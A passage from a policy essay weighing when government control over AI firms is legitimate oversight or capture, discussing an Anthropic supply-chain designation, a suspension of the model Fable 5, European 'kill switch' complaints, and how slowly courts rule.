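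By that test, the supply chain label against Anthropic was mostly capture. Congress had created the power, but Judge Lin concluded from the government's words and conduct that it wanted to make an example of the company. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens this conclusion, because the majority found real support for the department's fears and no retaliation. The Fable order is harder to classify. Officials had a specific report of danger and lifted the controls once Anthropic had responded, as a safety regulator should. But they used a secret letter, stretched an export rule, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If Congress wants officials to have this power, it can write the standards itself. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced a shutdown bill in July.

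Foreigners may see one state's control as capture even when that control is lawful. When the US government suspended Fable 5, European customers lost it too, and some European lawmakers complained of a "kill switch" that they had no say in using. At level 4, these customers can turn to another supplier, but at level 5 there may not be one, and they cannot vote in the state that gives the orders.

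Courts may also take too long to tell oversight from capture. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, and even the emergency order in California took 17 days. The Fable controls ended before any court had ruled on them. If a government seized a world-altering system, it could use the system long before a judge found the seizure illegal. A law would therefore need to bar officials from running the system until a court approved, and the evaluators would need the means to keep it switched off until then.
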